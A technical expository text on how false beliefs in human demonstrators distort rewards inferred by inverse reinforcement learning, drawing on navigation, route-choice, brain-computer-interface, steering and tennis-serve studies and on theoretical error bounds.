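Tian and colleagues' method uses the actions of people who are still learning to infer how their beliefs change. In the researchers' simplified Lunar Lander, the pilot only has to keep the craft upright, and is wrong about how strongly the engines turn it. The researchers gave the method the pilot's goal, and it learned to predict how the pilot's belief would change. They then used these predictions to plan a robot's actions to help the simulated pilot learn faster. The pilot's belief became accurate sooner than with practice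 alone.

The researchers also tried this with ten people who steered a robot arm by pointing a finger at a camera. They had altered the arm to drift in one direction. When the robot was teaching, it exaggerated the drift at first to make it more noticeable, and people's commands came closer to optimal. The researchers couldn't observe participants' beliefs, so they measured the quality of their commands instead. Better commands are consistent with more accurate beliefs, but people would also improve simply by getting used to the camera.

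Behaviour can also change because a person's goal changes, and Tian and colleagues' equations allow for either cause. In another of their simulations, a person steers a robot arm to put an object in one of three trays without noticing that only one has enough room. As the robot steers towards that tray, the person starts to aim for it too. The researchers model this as a change in what the person wants, but acknowledge that the immediate goal could have changed while the person's reward stayed the same. A person who wanted to put the object wherever it would fit, but was wrong about which trays had room, would behave in much the same way.

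## A traveller who does not know about a shortcut

The pilots in the last section knew what they could do but misjudged how the craft would respond. People can also be wrong about whether an option exists.

A traveller stands at a fork and wants to reach a goal. The traveller loses 1 point per step, with no discounting (γ = 1). A door at the fork leads to the goal in 3 steps, counting the step through it, while the road takes 7. The traveller believes the door is locked, so they always take the road.

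The door route is really worth −3 and the road −7, so the traveller gives up 4 points on every trip by taking the road. A learner with a model in which the door opens can explain this choice only by adding a penalty of more than 4 to the door route, so it infers that the traveller dislikes the door or the alley behind it.

The distortion formula gives a penalty of exactly 5. The traveller expects that trying the door would waste a step and leave them at the fork, still 7 steps from the goal, but it would actually leave them 2 steps from the goal. The difference in value is −7 − (−2) = −5. With this penalty, the door route is worth −8, one point less than the road, because the traveller expects to waste one step.

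### A penalty with no upper limit

The learner can't observe that one-point difference. As with a walker who never steps on the ledge, it can infer only a lower limit on the penalty. Its estimate of the penalty therefore depends on its prior, which is the probability it gives to each possible penalty before seeing any trips. Suppose the learner assumes that the traveller always picks the better route. If it starts with all penalties from 0 to 10 equally likely, its average estimate after watching the traveller is 7. With a range from 0 to 100, the average is 52.

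If the learner allows for noisy choices, every further trip along the road raises its estimate of the penalty, because a larger penalty makes the traveller less likely to take the door by accident. With an exponential prior that has a mean of 1, the most probable penalty is 6.2 after 10 trips, 8.6 after 100 and 10.9 after 1,000. Without a prior, the estimate would grow without limit.

The size of the penalty starts to matter when the road changes. If roadworks lengthen the road to 12 steps, an assistant with a penalty of 7 will switch to the door, but one with a penalty of 52 will keep sending the traveller along the road.

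The learner may be able to reward only kinds of places, which leaves it no way to penalise the door. If there is a café on the road, it can still explain the trips by giving the café a bonus of more than 4 points, which makes the café a spurious goal. In another town, an assistant with this reward would take the traveller four steps out of their way to pass a café. The bonus has to count only once per trip. Otherwise, the best plan would be to walk back and forth outside the café forever, losing 2 points and gaining more than 4 each time.

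The traveller's false belief can last for years because walking along the road gives no evidence about the door, whereas the user who had the buttons mixed up could have discovered the mistake with one press. The belief lasts only if the traveller never tries the door, even by accident. A soft-optimal traveller with the same noise as in earlier sections would try the "locked" door on 37% of visits to the fork, because they expect to lose only one step by doing so.

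The opposite mistake is to believe in a shortcut that doesn't exist. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a person who wants a robot to reach treasure quickly and compares two short stretches of its movement. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left side of the grid will reappear on the right, near the treasure, and so prefers the stretch in which it moves left. A learner that knows the grid doesn't wrap around, and assumes the person knows this too, infers a large reward at the left end.

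### Lunch at a closed noodle shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that infers both a person's beliefs and their preferences. In their task, someone walks through a small grid of streets to get lunch at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a donut store.

The model represents a person's ignorance as a probability for each possible state of the world, such as the noodle shop being open. The person plans with these probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule on seeing something new, such as a closed door. The learner considers many combinations of beliefs, tastes, noise and attitudes to delay, and calculates how probable each one is given the person's path.

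On one path, the person takes a long way round to the vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is closed. The person may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. If the learner models the person as expecting the shop to be open, the path is most plausible when the person likes noodles a lot. A learner that assumes the person knew the shop was closed can infer nothing about noodles, because liking them would not lead someone to a shop they knew was closed. It has to explain the detour in some other way, and an assistant using its reward would have no reason to suggest noodles.

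On the other path, the person heads for the café by the shortest route but turns off and eats at a donut store, although another branch of the store was closer to the start. Like the traveller at the door, the person may not know that the nearer branch is open. A learner that assumes the person did know may conclude that they prefer the donuts at the farther branch.

Temptation can also explain both paths, without any mistake about the shops. Evans and colleagues model it with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome at delay d by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the effect. This gives a meal close at hand an outsized advantage over a better one slightly further away. Their "Naive" person sets out for the café without expecting to give in to the donuts on the way. Their "Sophisticated" person foresees the temptation and takes the long way round to avoid it. The Naive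 person's one false belief is about their own future choices, not about what is open.

New information can help separate these explanations, as the sign did for the two walkers. A person who wanted noodles now knows that the shop is closed and can take the short route to the café next time, while a person avoiding donuts will keep taking the long one. If someone tells the donut eater about the nearer branch, they will go straight there if they just didn't know about it, but will set out for the café again if they are Naive.

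To see whether people reason the same way, Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain the donut path and 40 to explain the long way round. For each path, the participants' three most plausible kinds of explanation matched the learner's. False beliefs and simple preferences scored higher than temptation. In another experiment, 120 participants had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café, and knew that the person had accurate beliefs. They rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation.

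In a third experiment, fifty participants saw pictures of someone choosing the donut store twice and the café once, and 54% concluded that the person preferred the café. The learner assigned this a probability of 59%. A learner with no model of temptation infers a preference for donuts and treats the café trip as noise. The 54% has a reported margin of error of 7 points, so it may not be a true majority. The experiment also concerns temptation, not false beliefs. Agreement with people doesn't prove that the learner is right, because the person in the pictures had no real preference to check against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for future work.

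### Options the person never considered

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches their eye, and doesn't notice a cheaper, larger packet nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses this example to introduce errors about the choice set, the options a person chose from. The paper's learner uses the same exponential choice rule as a soft-optimal demonstrator, so the probability of each option depends on which others are in the set. If the traveller considered only the road, the probability of taking it is 1 whatever the traveller wants. A learner with the correct choice set would therefore learn nothing about the traveller's preferences from the trip, while one that adds the door to the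 set would treat the trip as evidence that the traveller prefers the road to the door.

This can make a learner infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose the learner starts with equal odds that the traveller dislikes walking (−1 per step) or enjoys it (+1 per step). The traveller considered the 7-step road and a 9-step riverside path, and took the road because it was shorter. The table shows how a single trip changes these odds, at the same noise level as before.

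| Routes the learner thinks the traveller considered | Odds after one trip |
|---|---|
| 7 and 9 steps (correct) | 7 to 1 that the traveller dislikes walking |
| 3, 7 and 9 steps | 7 to 1 that the traveller enjoys walking |
| 3 and 7 steps | 55 to 1 that the traveller enjoys walking |

In the last row, the traveller's choice is the worst one for someone who dislikes walking, out of the options in the learner's set. That set omits the riverside path, which would have shown that the traveller does care about distance.

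Freedman and colleagues sort these errors into five classes, each named with a letter and a number. A means that the person's set of options includes the best one, and B means that only the learner's set does. The number describes how the two sets differ. There is no class B1, because a learner that only leaves out some of the person's options cannot have a best option that the person lacks.

| Class | How the learner's set differs from the person's | Who has the best option | Average regret |
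|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves some options out | Both | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options | Both | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves some out and adds others | Both | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options | Only the learner | 0.228 |
| B3 | Leaves some out and adds others | Only the learner | 2.059 |

The regret figures come from simulations on four 20-by-20 grids with lava and a goal, with 24 randomly generated pairs of choice sets in each class. A simulated person picked the best path from their own set. The learner then inferred how much the person minded lava and time, and a robot acted on the result. Regret is the true reward the robot lost because the learner used the wrong choice set, so a negative figure means the error helped. The median was zero in every class, so the error often made no difference to the robot's behaviour. The average for B3 is high because of a few very bad cases, the worst of which had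 a regret of 24.7.

In one B3 example, the person had only two poor paths to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. Of the paths the learner assumed were available, that one was the longest and crossed the most lava. The learner therefore concluded that the person wanted long paths and lava, although the person's true reward penalised both.

The figures for A1 and A2 are mirror images because swapping the two choice sets turns a case of A1 into a case of A2, with the opposite regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if the person would choose the same option from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely to occur either way round. The traveller doesn't meet the first condition, since they would take the door if they knew it opened. A learner with a complete map is also unlikely to meet the second, because it will usually assume people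 have too many options and seldom too few.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the learner a large choice set, which makes B3 less likely. In the traveller's case, adding the riverside path cuts the odds in favour of the wrong conclusion from 55:1 to 7:1, but only removing the door reverses them. Most of the simulations also used random choice sets, so they provide little evidence about what real people overlook. In a more realistic test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and so missed one that avoided the lava altogether. The resulting regret was 0.666.

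### Route choice on real roads

Researchers who study real journeys rarely know which routes a traveller considered. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, describe a driver who avoids a toll road. The driver may dislike the price, have to reach a school by a deadline, lack a suitable vehicle, be avoiding traffic or not know about the road. The GPS record may also have a gap. A flexible reward function can fit the recorded route whichever of these six explanations is true.

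*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) learns a reward with 360 million parameters, nearly every one for a separate stretch of road. The model also uses features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. But it has no term for whether a driver knows a road, so if drivers skip a shortcut because they don't know about it, the model can only represent the shortcut as unattractive.

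Some of the largest learned rewards correct mistakes in the map. In Spokane, the map data wrongly listed a stretch with flexible posts across it as drivable, and the model learned a large penalty for that stretch. This usefully keeps the app from sending drivers into the posts. But the model could have learned the same penalty if the road had been open and drivers had avoided it because they wrongly believed it was blocked. In Nottingham, the map data heavily penalised a road because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers evidently knew the gate was open, and the model learned a large positive adjustment that cancelled that penalty.

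Barnes and colleagues did not measure how much of the learned reward comes from drivers not knowing about routes. It could be very little, because the drivers were using navigation during these trips, and the app may have shown them roads they wouldn't have found themselves. The researchers removed noisy and suboptimal trips, but acknowledge that the model will still learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want. Their main test can't detect such errors, since it counts how often the model's best route exactly matches the driver's. The worldwide driving model matched 49.6% of trips, compared with 38.9% for choosing the fastest predicted route.

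Drivers elsewhere often don't take the fastest route either. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, tracked cars around Minneapolis and St Paul by GPS and found that only about 34% of all trips, and 13.5% of commutes, followed the fastest path exactly. But about half of all trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest path, and almost 90% took less than 5 minutes longer. Some drivers may not have known the faster route, but others may have stopped for coffee, dropped off a child or preferred the road they took.

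Asking people what they believe narrows down the possible explanations for their choices. Vreeswijk, Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *Perception bias in route choice*, asked people in the Dutch city of Enschede to choose between routes and estimate how long each one took. The fastest route accounted for 41% of choices, but almost 80% of respondents chose the route they believed was fastest. They generally overestimated travel times, and more so for the routes they had rejected. A learner that used the true times would have to attribute many of these choices to a preference for slower roads.

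Some of that bias may come from people justifying a choice they made for another reason. The bias against rejected routes was strongest among people who knew the route or clearly preferred the one they chose, so familiarity did not remove it. *Network Structure and Travel Time Perception* likewise notes that travellers typically misjudge travel times even between home and work.

In February 2014, a strike on the London Underground closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of two days, forcing many commuters to find another route. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel card records to see whether these commuters went back to their old routes afterwards.

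They studied 6,946 commuters who had used the same pair of stations on all ten working days before the strike. By the last working day of the study, a week after services returned to normal, the share who had switched was 5.4 percentage points higher among people who had changed their journey during the strike than among those who had not. Some of these people may have been more willing to switch anyway. When the researchers instead compared commuters whose usual stations had closed with the rest, the difference was 2.6 points. They consider this an underestimate because it leaves out people who normally changed trains at a closed station.

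The old routes were available again, so commuters who stayed with a new route had probably found a better one. The effect was stronger in areas where the Underground map distorts distances more, which suggests that poor information had kept some people from finding these routes earlier. A learner that assumed commuters knew the whole network, and was given only their trips from before the strike, would have inferred that these commuters disliked the routes they later adopted.

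## Cursor control, virtual steering and tennis serves with known goals

Researchers could only guess what the London commuters wanted from their journeys. Goals are much clearer in a laboratory task, where an experimenter sets the target, or in a professional sport, where the rules define what counts as winning. Researchers can then reverse the usual inference by taking the reward as given and searching for beliefs that would make the recorded choices sensible, as Reddy and colleagues did with their Lunar Lander players.

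Knowing the reward isn't enough to determine the beliefs. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns and show that there can be many more beliefs to infer than choice probabilities to infer them from, so researchers have to allow only a few kinds of false belief. They also have to be right about the goal, because the method will treat any other wish, such as a Lunar Lander player's wish to come down fast for fun, as a false belief.

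None of the cursor, steering and tennis studies inferred a reward, so any claim about what reward a learner would infer from the same behaviour is an extrapolation from their results.

### Monkeys moving a cursor with brain activity

Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, trained two rhesus monkeys to move a cursor to targets on a screen through a brain-computer interface. The researchers recorded tens of neurons in the primary motor cortex, an area that helps to control movement. Every 33 milliseconds, a formula turned the neurons' activity into movement of the cursor:

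x_t = A x_{t−1} + B u_t + b

Here x_t is the cursor's position and velocity, and u_t is the recorded activity. The experimenters set the numbers A, B and b, so they know the true dynamics exactly, which is rare in studies of real behaviour.

The monkeys reached the target on nearly every attempt, in less than a second on average, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout path. Golub and colleagues wanted to know whether these detours were random slips or came from a wrong idea about how neural activity moves the cursor. They represented the monkey's idea with the same formula but with separate values of A, B and b.

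A monkey sees the cursor with a delay. The neurons' activity took at least 100 milliseconds to reflect a new target in one monkey and at least 133 in the other. In the model, the monkey uses its believed formula to predict where the cursor is now, then aims straight at the target from there. The fitting procedure finds the believed formula under which the recorded activity best fits this description.

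The researchers then tested the fitted beliefs on attempts they had left out of the fitting. The mismatch between the believed and true formulas explained about 65% of the error in the cursor's direction (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other). Even when the cursor wandered, the monkey's activity would usually have sent it straight to the target if the believed formula had been the true one.

Golub and colleagues checked several other explanations:

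- The monkeys might have been unable to produce the activity needed for some directions. But they produced the full range, with gaps that were typically smaller than a quarter of a degree.
- The fitted formula might have cancelled out random noise that the neurons shared. The researchers simulated monkeys with accurate beliefs and the same noise, and the fitted formula then gave larger errors than the true one, the opposite of the real result.
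- The fit might have picked up accidental patterns. When the researchers shuffled the neural activity in a way that left the cursor's movements unchanged, the fitted formula no longer explained any of the error.

It is less clear that the fitted formula represents a belief. The fitting procedure uses the targets' positions, so it will find any pattern in the neurons that indicates the target's direction, whether or not the monkey expects that pattern to move the cursor. A version of the model in which the monkey makes no prediction had similar errors, although it did not match the timing of the monkeys' corrections.

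The best evidence that the formula reflects something the monkey had learned comes from 36 experiments in which the researchers changed B partway through. The fitted formula gradually moved towards the new true formula and moved back after they restored the original B.

These results also bear on the reviewer's question of how a user could see the effects of their actions and still keep a false belief. The monkeys saw the cursor throughout, yet the mismatch stayed about the same over a block of attempts with unchanged controls, and some of it remained after they had adapted to a new B. A user with two buttons can test each one separately, but a monkey sees only the combined effect of dozens of neurons, which makes it much harder to find out which neurons' effects it has misjudged.

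A reward learner would normally see the cursor but not the neurons. When Golub and colleagues fitted their model to the cursor's velocity alone, it explained essentially none of the error. To see how this can happen, suppose the cursor's speed is the sum of two neurons' activity, but the monkey acts as if the second neuron counted for half. If the neurons' activity is 2 and 0, the speed is 2, as the monkey intends. If it is 0 and 2, the speed is still 2, but the monkey intended 1. The cursor moves identically in both cases, so an observer needs the neural recording to detect the mistake.

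A learner that assumed the monkeys' beliefs were accurate would probably still identify the right target, because the monkeys nearly always reached it. It would have to treat their detours as noise or as a lack of interest in going straight. It would probably be less accurate about their speed preferences. According to the fitted beliefs, the monkeys meant to move the cursor faster than it actually moved on the way to the target, and to keep it stiller while they waited for a target to appear. The learned reward would therefore tend to include a preference for moving slowly and too little concern for holding still.

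### Overshooting a remembered place

In *A Dynamic Bayesian Observer Model Reveals Origins of Bias* (2018), people steered through a virtual environment to a remembered place. They used optic flow, the visual motion a moving person sees, to judge how far they had gone, and they generally travelled too far.

The study compares two explanations. People may expect to be moving slowly, and so underestimate their speed when the visual evidence is uncertain. Or they may judge their speed correctly but gradually lose track of the distance they have covered, which researchers call leaky integration. Either way, they think they have further to go than they do.

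A calculation shows how different trips can distinguish between the explanations. One person perceives their speed as 80% of its true value. The other perceives speed correctly, but their memory of each metre travelled fades with a time constant of 27 seconds. The table shows where each person stops.

| | Target at 10 m, speed 1 m/s | Target at 20 m, speed 1 m/s | Target at 10 m, speed 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
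| Underestimates speed | 12.5 m | 25 m | 12.5 m |
| Forgets distance | 12.5 m | 36.4 m | 11.1 m |

The expectation of slow speeds explained people's actual errors better than leaky integration did.

The person in the first row overshoots, like the pilot who underestimated thrust, so a reward learner would probably either put the goal too far away or infer that the person enjoys travelling. The person who forgets would look the same on a single 10-metre trip, even though their error is about their position rather than the joystick's effect.

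On long trips the bias reversed, and people stopped short. The study attributes this to growing uncertainty about position. Stopping early can be sensible if uncertainty increases with every metre, because travelling further makes the target harder to hit. Suppose the target is small and the person's uncertainty follows a normal distribution. The best plan is to aim 1% short if the standard deviation is 10% of the distance travelled, and 17% short if it is 50%.

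A learner that ignored this uncertainty would infer a taste for travel from the short trips and a dislike of it from the long ones. Only the apparent taste comes from a false belief, so an assistant that corrected people's sense of speed would not change the apparent dislike.

### Sluggish steering in the dark

*Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration* (Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2022) used a similar task to study false beliefs about the controls themselves. Participants saw a target for one second and then steered to where it had been. The time constant that determined how quickly the vehicle responded to the joystick drifted from trial to trial. At 0.6 seconds, the joystick more or less set the speed, as on an ordinary road. At 3 seconds, it mainly set the acceleration, and steering felt more like driving on ice.

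On some trials, participants had only optic flow to guide them. On others they sat in the dark on a moving platform, and on the rest they had both optic flow and platform motion. Nobody told them how close they came to the target.

On average, participants covered 76% of the distance in the dark, 88% with optic flow and 85% with both. For a given target, they went further when the steering was sluggish, as they would if they underestimated how long a sluggish vehicle keeps moving and so braked too little. The researchers had matched the average travel times, and they calculated that the remaining differences in speed would have had the opposite effect.

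Their model treats each participant's belief about the time constant as a compromise between a prior expectation and the evidence from the current trial. It works with the logarithm of the time constant, and gives the evidence a weight of

λ² / (1 + λ²)

where λ is the spread of the prior divided by the spread of the evidence. The average λ was 0.30 in the dark and 1.02 with optic flow, so a participant with the average value gives the evidence a weight of 8% in the dark and 51% with optic flow. If the prior is centred on 1.8 seconds, roughly the typical value in the experiment, the participant in the dark will believe that a time constant of 0.6 seconds is about 1.6 and that one of 3 seconds is about 1.9. They will steer almost as if the controls never changed.

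Stavropoulos and colleagues then used these beliefs to work out where participants thought they had stopped. The believed stopping places no longer depended on the true time constant. This is partly because the researchers chose the model's parameters to keep the believed stopping places close together for each target, but that choice didn't guarantee the result. A model in which participants assumed one fixed time constant did about as well in the dark and much worse when they could see optic flow. Two other models also failed. If participants in the dark had reused their estimate from the last trial with optic flow, the time constant would have had a weaker effect than it did. If they had reacted to their senses without estimating the time constant, the effect would have been stronger.

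The false belief explains why participants' errors changed with the controls, but not why they stopped short on average. The model measures errors from each participant's usual stopping place, not from the target. The researchers attributed the average shortfall to uncertainty about position, as in the earlier study.

A learner that assumed participants knew the time constant would probably infer that they disliked braking, especially in the dark, where they adjusted their braking least. If the learner could infer a different goal instead, it would place the goal further away on sluggish trials than on responsive ones. Participants had no reason to want a different goal when the joystick changed, so an inferred goal that changed with the joystick would be a sign that the learner had mistaken a belief for a preference.

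### Estimating beliefs and costs together

Both steering studies assume that people wanted to stop at the target. Some participants may also have wanted to finish quickly or move the joystick less. Neuroscientists developed a method called inverse rational control that allows for such preferences. It assumes that a person or animal plans well using its own, possibly mistaken, model of the task, and searches for the combination of believed dynamics and subjective costs that makes the recorded actions most likely.

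The pilot's single push shows why this is difficult. A pilot who believes that each unit of push moves the craft m_b metres, and has an effort weight of w, will choose a push of

u = 10 m_b / (m_b² + w)

A push of 10 units fits a pilot who believes m_b = 1 and doesn't mind effort. It fits equally well if the pilot believes m_b = 0.8 and has an effort weight of 0.16. An experimenter can't tell which is right from this push alone, but could by adding a known penalty, such as deducting 1 point per squared unit of push. The first pilot would then push with 5 units and the second with 4.4.

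If researchers estimate costs as well as beliefs, they don't have to assume that the known goal is the only one, but their experiment then has to vary something that affects costs and beliefs differently. Varying the joystick's time constant, for example, helps only if they also have a model of how people's beliefs respond to it.

### Tennis serves

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) examines how professional tennis players choose between serving to the receiver's left, to the right or straight at the body. These players have years of practice and a lot of money at stake, which are reasons to expect their beliefs about their own game to be accurate. One player serves throughout a service game, which goes to the first player with at least four points and a lead of at least two. The researchers assume that the server's only goal is to win this game.

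For each pair of players, the researchers estimated how often a serve in each direction lands in and how often the server then wins the point. These probabilities can depend on the score and on the directions of the previous two first serves, because repeating a recent movement may be easier. Game theory predicts that a server who mixes directions optimally against a well-prepared receiver will win equally often with each one, because if one direction did better, the server should use it more.

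Anderson and colleagues analysed ten pairings of elite men on hard courts. For nine of them, they rejected the hypothesis that the server's choices were equally likely to win the point. They then asked what the servers would have to believe for their choices to make sense. Their model uses the same exponential choice rule as a soft-optimal demonstrator, with very little noise. In different versions of the model, the server plans for the whole game, the current point or only the current serve.

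The estimated beliefs greatly understated the differences between the three serve directions. In the version that plans for the whole game, they were also too pessimistic about how often serves would be faults and how often the server would win the point when the serve landed in. The table gives the server's chance of winning a service game in five of the ten pairings. The last column shows what the server could achieve by always choosing the best direction if the receiver didn't adapt.

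| Server and receiver | As actually played | According to the estimated beliefs | With the best serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 58% | 87% |
| Nadal to Federer | 81% | 64% | 88% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 82% | 76% | 88% |

Across all ten pairings, the best serves would raise the chance of winning a game by 6 to 20 percentage points. The gains are so large partly because tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. A player who raises their chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises their chance of winning the game from 50% to 62%.

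The pessimism is less certain than the table suggests, because the version that plans for the whole game fitted best in only one pairing. In seven others, the best-fitting version had a server who looked no further than the current point or serve. The beliefs in those versions imply nearly the right overall chance of winning, so the error is mainly about which direction is better. The estimated probabilities also have to account for both the serves and the results of the points, so they are a compromise between what would explain the server's decisions and what actually happened.

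*Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023), however, used nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches and found that men won at rates very close to the theory's prediction. Anderson and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the effect of previous serves. When they left this effect out, they rejected equal chances for only two of the ten pairings. Yet in eight of the ten, they found no significant evidence that the results of serves depended on previous directions. The case for false beliefs therefore relies heavily on an effect that is hard to detect in the results.

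The gains may also be exaggerated. With only 100 to 200 service games for a typical pairing, some directions will look good by luck, and a strategy that always picks the best-looking direction will sometimes pick these. The gains held up when the researchers tested their strategies against 500 random variations of the estimated probabilities. But the variations were centred on the same estimates used to choose the strategies, so a lucky direction would still look good on average. Choosing the strategy from half of the matches and testing it on the other half would be a stricter check.

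A server may also know things the records don't include, such as that the receiver is tired. Anderson and colleagues reply that their strategies win more often on average despite using less information than the player has. But they don't recommend that professionals adopt these strategies, because a receiver would eventually notice the pattern and adapt.

A reward learner that used the measured probabilities, and assumed the server knew them, would attribute the same serves to preferences. Suppose that serves to the left win 70% of points and serves to the body win 60%, but the server believes that both win 65% and uses them equally often. If the learner can add a bonus for each direction, it will infer that hitting a body serve is worth an extra tenth of a point to the server. If it can adjust only how much the server wants to win the point, it will infer that the server doesn't care about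 winning, because only a value of zero explains an even split.

Some players may enjoy certain serves, or avoid ones that strain a sore shoulder. Because Anderson and colleagues allow no goal except winning, their method would treat a lasting preference like this as a false belief. Asking players what they are trying to do could help distinguish the two. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) compares where college players say they aim, where they actually aim and where they should aim given how accurately they serve. The players in this experiment did not play out the points, so the researchers had to estimate the chance of winning from other data.

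## How large the error in the learned reward can be

As the tennis serves showed, the same false belief can lead to a small or very large error in the learned reward, depending on what the learner can adjust.

Two theoretical results about the size of this error seem to conflict. Hong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the error shrinks as the demonstrator's beliefs become more accurate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that under the standard models of behaviour, any false belief about dynamics, however small, can lead to a learned reward that is not even roughly correct.

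### A bound that shrinks with the false belief

Hong and colleagues start from behaviour rather than beliefs. Let π_D be the demonstrator's actual policy and π_M the policy that the learner's model predicts for someone with the true reward. They measure the difference in each state by the KL divergence:

D = Σ_a π_D(a|s) log( π_D(a|s) / π_M(a|s) )

This is zero if the two policies agree, and it grows as the demonstrator does things that the model considers unlikely. If θ is the list of numbers that define the true reward and θ_L is the learner's estimate, their main theorem is

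E ‖θ_L − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) E_s D

The left side is the expected squared error in the reward, and the right side averages D over the states the demonstrator visits. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which means that the log probability of any action, plotted against the reward numbers, bends downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c.

The argument for this bound assumes plentiful records. The learner picks the reward that maximizes the average log probability its model gives the recorded choices. Moving from that reward to the true one lowers the average by at most D, because the model falls short of a perfect fit by D at the true reward, and no reward can do better than a perfect fit. Because of the curvature, the average also falls by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two rewards, so that squared distance is at most 2D/c.

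The navigator on the ice and the walker near the ledge both satisfy the assumption if the learner adjusts one number within the range used here. That number is the value of the village (between 1 and 8) for the navigator and the penalty for a fall (between 50 and 590) for the walker.

| | Navigator | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the believed probability | 50 points | 9 points |
| Divergence D | 0.23 | 2.2 |
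| Curvature c | 0.014 | 0.0000045 |
| Largest error the theorem allows | 5.6 | 980 |
| Actual error | 5 | 540 |

The bound is quite close to the actual error in both cases, but for the walker it allows a large error. The curvature includes the square of the true probability of the outcome whose reward the learner is adjusting, which is 0.3² for the village and 0.01² for the fall. A rare outcome has little influence on behaviour, so the learner has to change that outcome's reward a lot to explain a modest change in behaviour.

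### What the bound assumes

The theorem requires the true reward to fit the records better than any other reward under the correct model of the demonstrator. A learner with a separate number for every action fails this condition, as in the commuter example, where many rewards fit the records exactly. Hong and colleagues treat this ambiguity as a separate problem and assume it is absent.

Strong log-concavity can fail too. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as the reward parameter θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a 3-by-3 grid, where going up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best choice only when θ is below 4 or above 6. It is worth the same at θ = 2 and θ = 8, so a learner that sees only this choice cannot tell the two rewards apart.

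Watching the rest of the trip might help, because the demonstrator's next moves could show which of the two amounts they were after. The same applies more generally to a maximum causal entropy learner with weights on features. If we add up the discounted log probabilities of all the choices on a trip, the values of the intermediate states cancel on average. This leaves the trip's total reward minus the value of the starting state, which is concave in the weights. The assumption can therefore fail for a single square and still hold, at least in a weaker form, for whole trips.

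### From beliefs to behaviour

To connect behaviour with beliefs, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by the error in the believed dynamics:

E_s D ≤ 2 |A| R_max Δ_P / (1 − γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward or penalty per step. Δ_P is the total absolute difference between the believed and true next-state probabilities, for the action where this total is largest. Moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another gives Δ_P = 0.02. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how large the next state's value can be, and the other appears because the demonstrator can repeat the mistake at every later step.

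With 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.98, as in the researchers' lava grids, and a maximum reward of 1, the constant is 2 × 5 / 0.02² = 25,000. The bound then allows a divergence of up to 500 when a belief is wrong by one percentage point. But a soft-optimal model here gives every action a probability of at least about e^(−102), so the divergence cannot exceed about 102 whatever the demonstrator believes. The bound is tighter than this only if Δ_P is below 0.004, an error of about a fifth of a percentage point. With γ = 1, as for the navigator and the walker, the bound gives no limit.

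A more careful proof could remove the factor of 5 for the number of actions, but not the 2,500 that comes from the discount factor. In the simulations on those grids, a demonstrator who expected never to slip had a Δ_P of 0.6. The simulations agree with the bound, but the bound is so loose that they were unlikely to contradict it.

Together, the two results limit the squared error in the learned reward to a constant multiple of the belief error. Making the belief error 100 times smaller therefore makes the upper limit on the reward error only 10 times smaller.

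Hong and colleagues also prove that the error can be large without log-concavity. If actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a wheel, then for any set of records they can construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts, but for whom the squared error in the reward is more than half the largest possible. In their illustration, the learner sees one action and concludes that θ is near 1. The true θ is near 0, but the demonstrator is unusually likely to choose actions in a tiny range around the recorded one. The range is so narrow that this barely changes the demonstrator's behaviour overall.

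The construction shows that similar behaviour alone doesn't guarantee a similar reward. But it depends on knowing in advance which actions the records will contain, so Hong and colleagues think it is unlikely to matter in practice. The strange attraction also needn't correspond to any false belief about dynamics, and a person who misjudges the ice is wrong in a more regular way.

### Why no error is small enough to be safe

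Skalse and Abate's result does concern false beliefs about dynamics. Suppose an action gains 1,000 points with probability 0.99 and loses 99,000 with probability 0.01. On average it is worth exactly zero. A demonstrator who thinks the chance of the loss is 0.011 values it at

0.989 × 1,000 − 0.011 × 99,000 = −100

The belief is wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, but a learner that uses the true odds will infer that the demonstrator dislikes the action by 100 points, provided the demonstrator's choices are noisy enough for the learner to measure this value. As with the walker, the false penalty is the belief error times the gap between the outcomes, or 0.001 × 100,000. A belief error a thousand times smaller would produce the same penalty if the gap were a thousand times larger.

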